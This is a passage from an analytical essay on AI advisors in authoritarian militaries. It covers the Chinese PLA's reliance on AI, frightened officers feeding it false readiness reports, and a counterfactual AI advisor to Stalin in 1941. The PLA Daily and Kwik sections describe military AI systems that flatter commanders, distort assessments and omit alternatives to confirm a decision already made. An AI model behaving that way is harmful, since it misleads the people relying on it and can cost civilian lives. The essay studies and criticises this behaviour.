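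Later writers have applied the argument to China's People's Liberation Army. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes a leadership that hopes predictive technology will make up for its army's lack of combat experience, while subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders. The political scientist Jaehwan Lim gives the most detailed account in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). By January 2026 Xi Jinping had removed five of the six men he had appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Some American researchers think the leadership hopes AI will compensate for officers it does not trust.

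Lim argues that frightened officers will exaggerate their units' readiness and that the AI will learn from their reports. This would most harm systems that help commanders make decisions, since those rely on what officers write. Systems that track submarines or pick out targets rely mainly on sensors, so they are much less vulnerable to false reports. Likewise, in 1941, border guards' counts of German aircraft were better material for an AI advisor than Golikov's opinion of what Germany would do next.

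Lim also searched about 57,000 articles about AI, command or party control from *PLA Daily*, the commission's newspaper. Well over a hundred discussed both AI and data integrity, but none connected bad data with officers' fear of a purge. Lim counted keywords and did not read every article closely, and he accepts that the newspaper's writers may see the connection and be unable to print it. Either way, the army cannot discuss the problem there.

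### Advice on flattering military AI

*PLA Daily* has been more open about flattery by machines. On 9 June 2026 it published a warning about AI sycophancy, which Liu reported in the South China Morning Post article *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. The *PLA Daily* article blamed sycophancy on how developers train models and the feedback people give them. It warned that a flattering system could distort its assessments and leave out alternatives in order to support a choice the commander had already made, and that the dangers "far exceed those in daily life".

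The newspaper returned to the limits of AI in command on 5 November. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* ("Uncertainty in Intelligent Command") said that AI had embedded uncertainty, less visibly, in every link of the chain of command rather than removing it. So an official newspaper can warn Chinese officers that a computer may flatter them, but it does not discuss how their own fear affects the computer's data.

The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik made a similar case in *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), a year before the June article. A summary from his employer, the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025), gives the example of an officer who wants to hear that a target is clear of civilians. A flattering system confirms it, although a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. Kwik expects such systems to strengthen their users' existing biases in the short term, and to lead the whole organisation to trust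 the systems too much in the long term. He predicts these harms by reasoning and does not measure them.

Kwik recommends changing the models first. Developers can train them on examples in which someone challenges a false assumption, and penalise inaccurate agreement. He does not think design can ever remove the problem completely, so he also wants officers to learn how sycophancy works and to avoid wording that invites it. The British tests, in which models agreed most with users who said they were convinced, suggest this would help. He also proposes that armed forces develop tools and procedures to limit the damage when a system still flatters its users.

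Nobody could have ordered Stalin to take a course on how to question an AI system, as an army can order a captain to. A procedure that bypassed him might have worked better. If an officer on the General Staff had put a fixed, neutral question to the system every day, it would have produced an estimate without first being given Stalin's opinion, and the officer would also have known the answer.

### Timoshenko, Zhukov and the district commanders

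Bar-Joseph writes that Stalin was the only Soviet decision-maker in 1941. This was true of mobilisation and war, but not of every precaution, as Kuznetsov's alert to the fleet shows.

Timoshenko and Zhukov deferred to Stalin partly because they assumed he had better information. Suppose Zhukov thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of an attack. He then learns that Stalin doubts it, and judges that a leader with secret information would be three times as likely to doubt an attack if none was coming as if one was. His probability falls to 33 per cent. But if he has read the same full estimate as Stalin, he knows that Stalin's doubt does not come from a secret report, and he has no reason to lower his probability.

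An estimate shared among Soviet leaders would therefore have removed one reason for deferring to Stalin, though they would still have feared him. It would have helped only if it was candid. Golikov sent his assessment of 20 March to a wide circle of Soviet leaders, but it was slanted, and circulating it only spread the slant.

The generals also had the blind spot that Roberts describes. They could have fully believed a forecast of invasion and still left their armies where they were, because they expected to stop the Germans at the frontier and then attack. To help them, the advisor would have had to examine the Soviet plan as well as the German one, and perhaps remind them how quickly German tanks had broken through in France.

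The commanders of the border districts would have needed less persuading, because the most useful steps they could take, such as dispersing their aircraft, were small enough that even a 15 per cent chance of an attack justified them. But the commanders were afraid of being blamed for provoking Germany, and an AI advisor's estimate would not have protected them.

Stalin could have dealt with this by agreeing in advance what a commander might do at each level of danger. If the risk of attack reached 10 per cent, for example, the districts could have dispersed their aircraft without asking, and at 25 per cent they could have manned the fortifications at night. Mobilisation, the step he feared most, would still have required his order.

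### One reader or several

An AI advisor that reported only to Stalin would have been the easiest to keep secret, and he could have ignored its warnings without anyone knowing he had received them. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials can read, because they want to know what the public thinks without letting the public find out. Stalin might have wanted the same secrecy from an AI advisor. But if he had been its only reader, nobody else would have noticed when it began to agree with him too much.

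| Who reads the estimate | What it makes possible | Cost in secrecy | Cost in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin alone | A change of mind, if he accepts it | Lowest | None, except to the people who run the system |
| Stalin, Timoshenko and Zhukov | A joint challenge, with draft orders ready | Small, since the two generals already know the war plans | They know what he was told |
| The district commanders as well | Local precautions within hours | Higher, with more readers and more messages to intercept | Commanders may act before he decides |

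Each extra reader increases the risk of a leak. If each has a 2 per cent chance of giving the estimate away, the chance of a leak is about 6 per cent with three readers and about 45 per cent with thirty. The Germans would have learned from a leak which signs had exposed them. They could then have let their ships at Riga finish loading, or sent Moscow a list of false demands.

Stalin could have reduced that risk by sending the districts only a danger level and keeping the evidence in Moscow. Churchill did something similar when he attributed Enigma decrypts to a trusted agent, which left Stalin unable to judge the warning. A district commander with standing orders for each level would have been in a better position than Stalin, because he would not have needed to know why the level had risen.

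Stalin would probably have worried more about losing control over his officials. Officials who have read the same estimate know that the others have too, and can raise it with the leader together. If he ignores it and disaster follows, they also know he was warned. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler with a history of repression has the most to lose if his subordinates turn on him, so he has the strongest reason to keep such an estimate to himself.

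Letting Timoshenko and Zhukov read the advisor's estimate would have been the smallest change, since it would have added only two readers, who would have had to draft the orders. Even then, they could not have put the army on alert without Stalin's approval.
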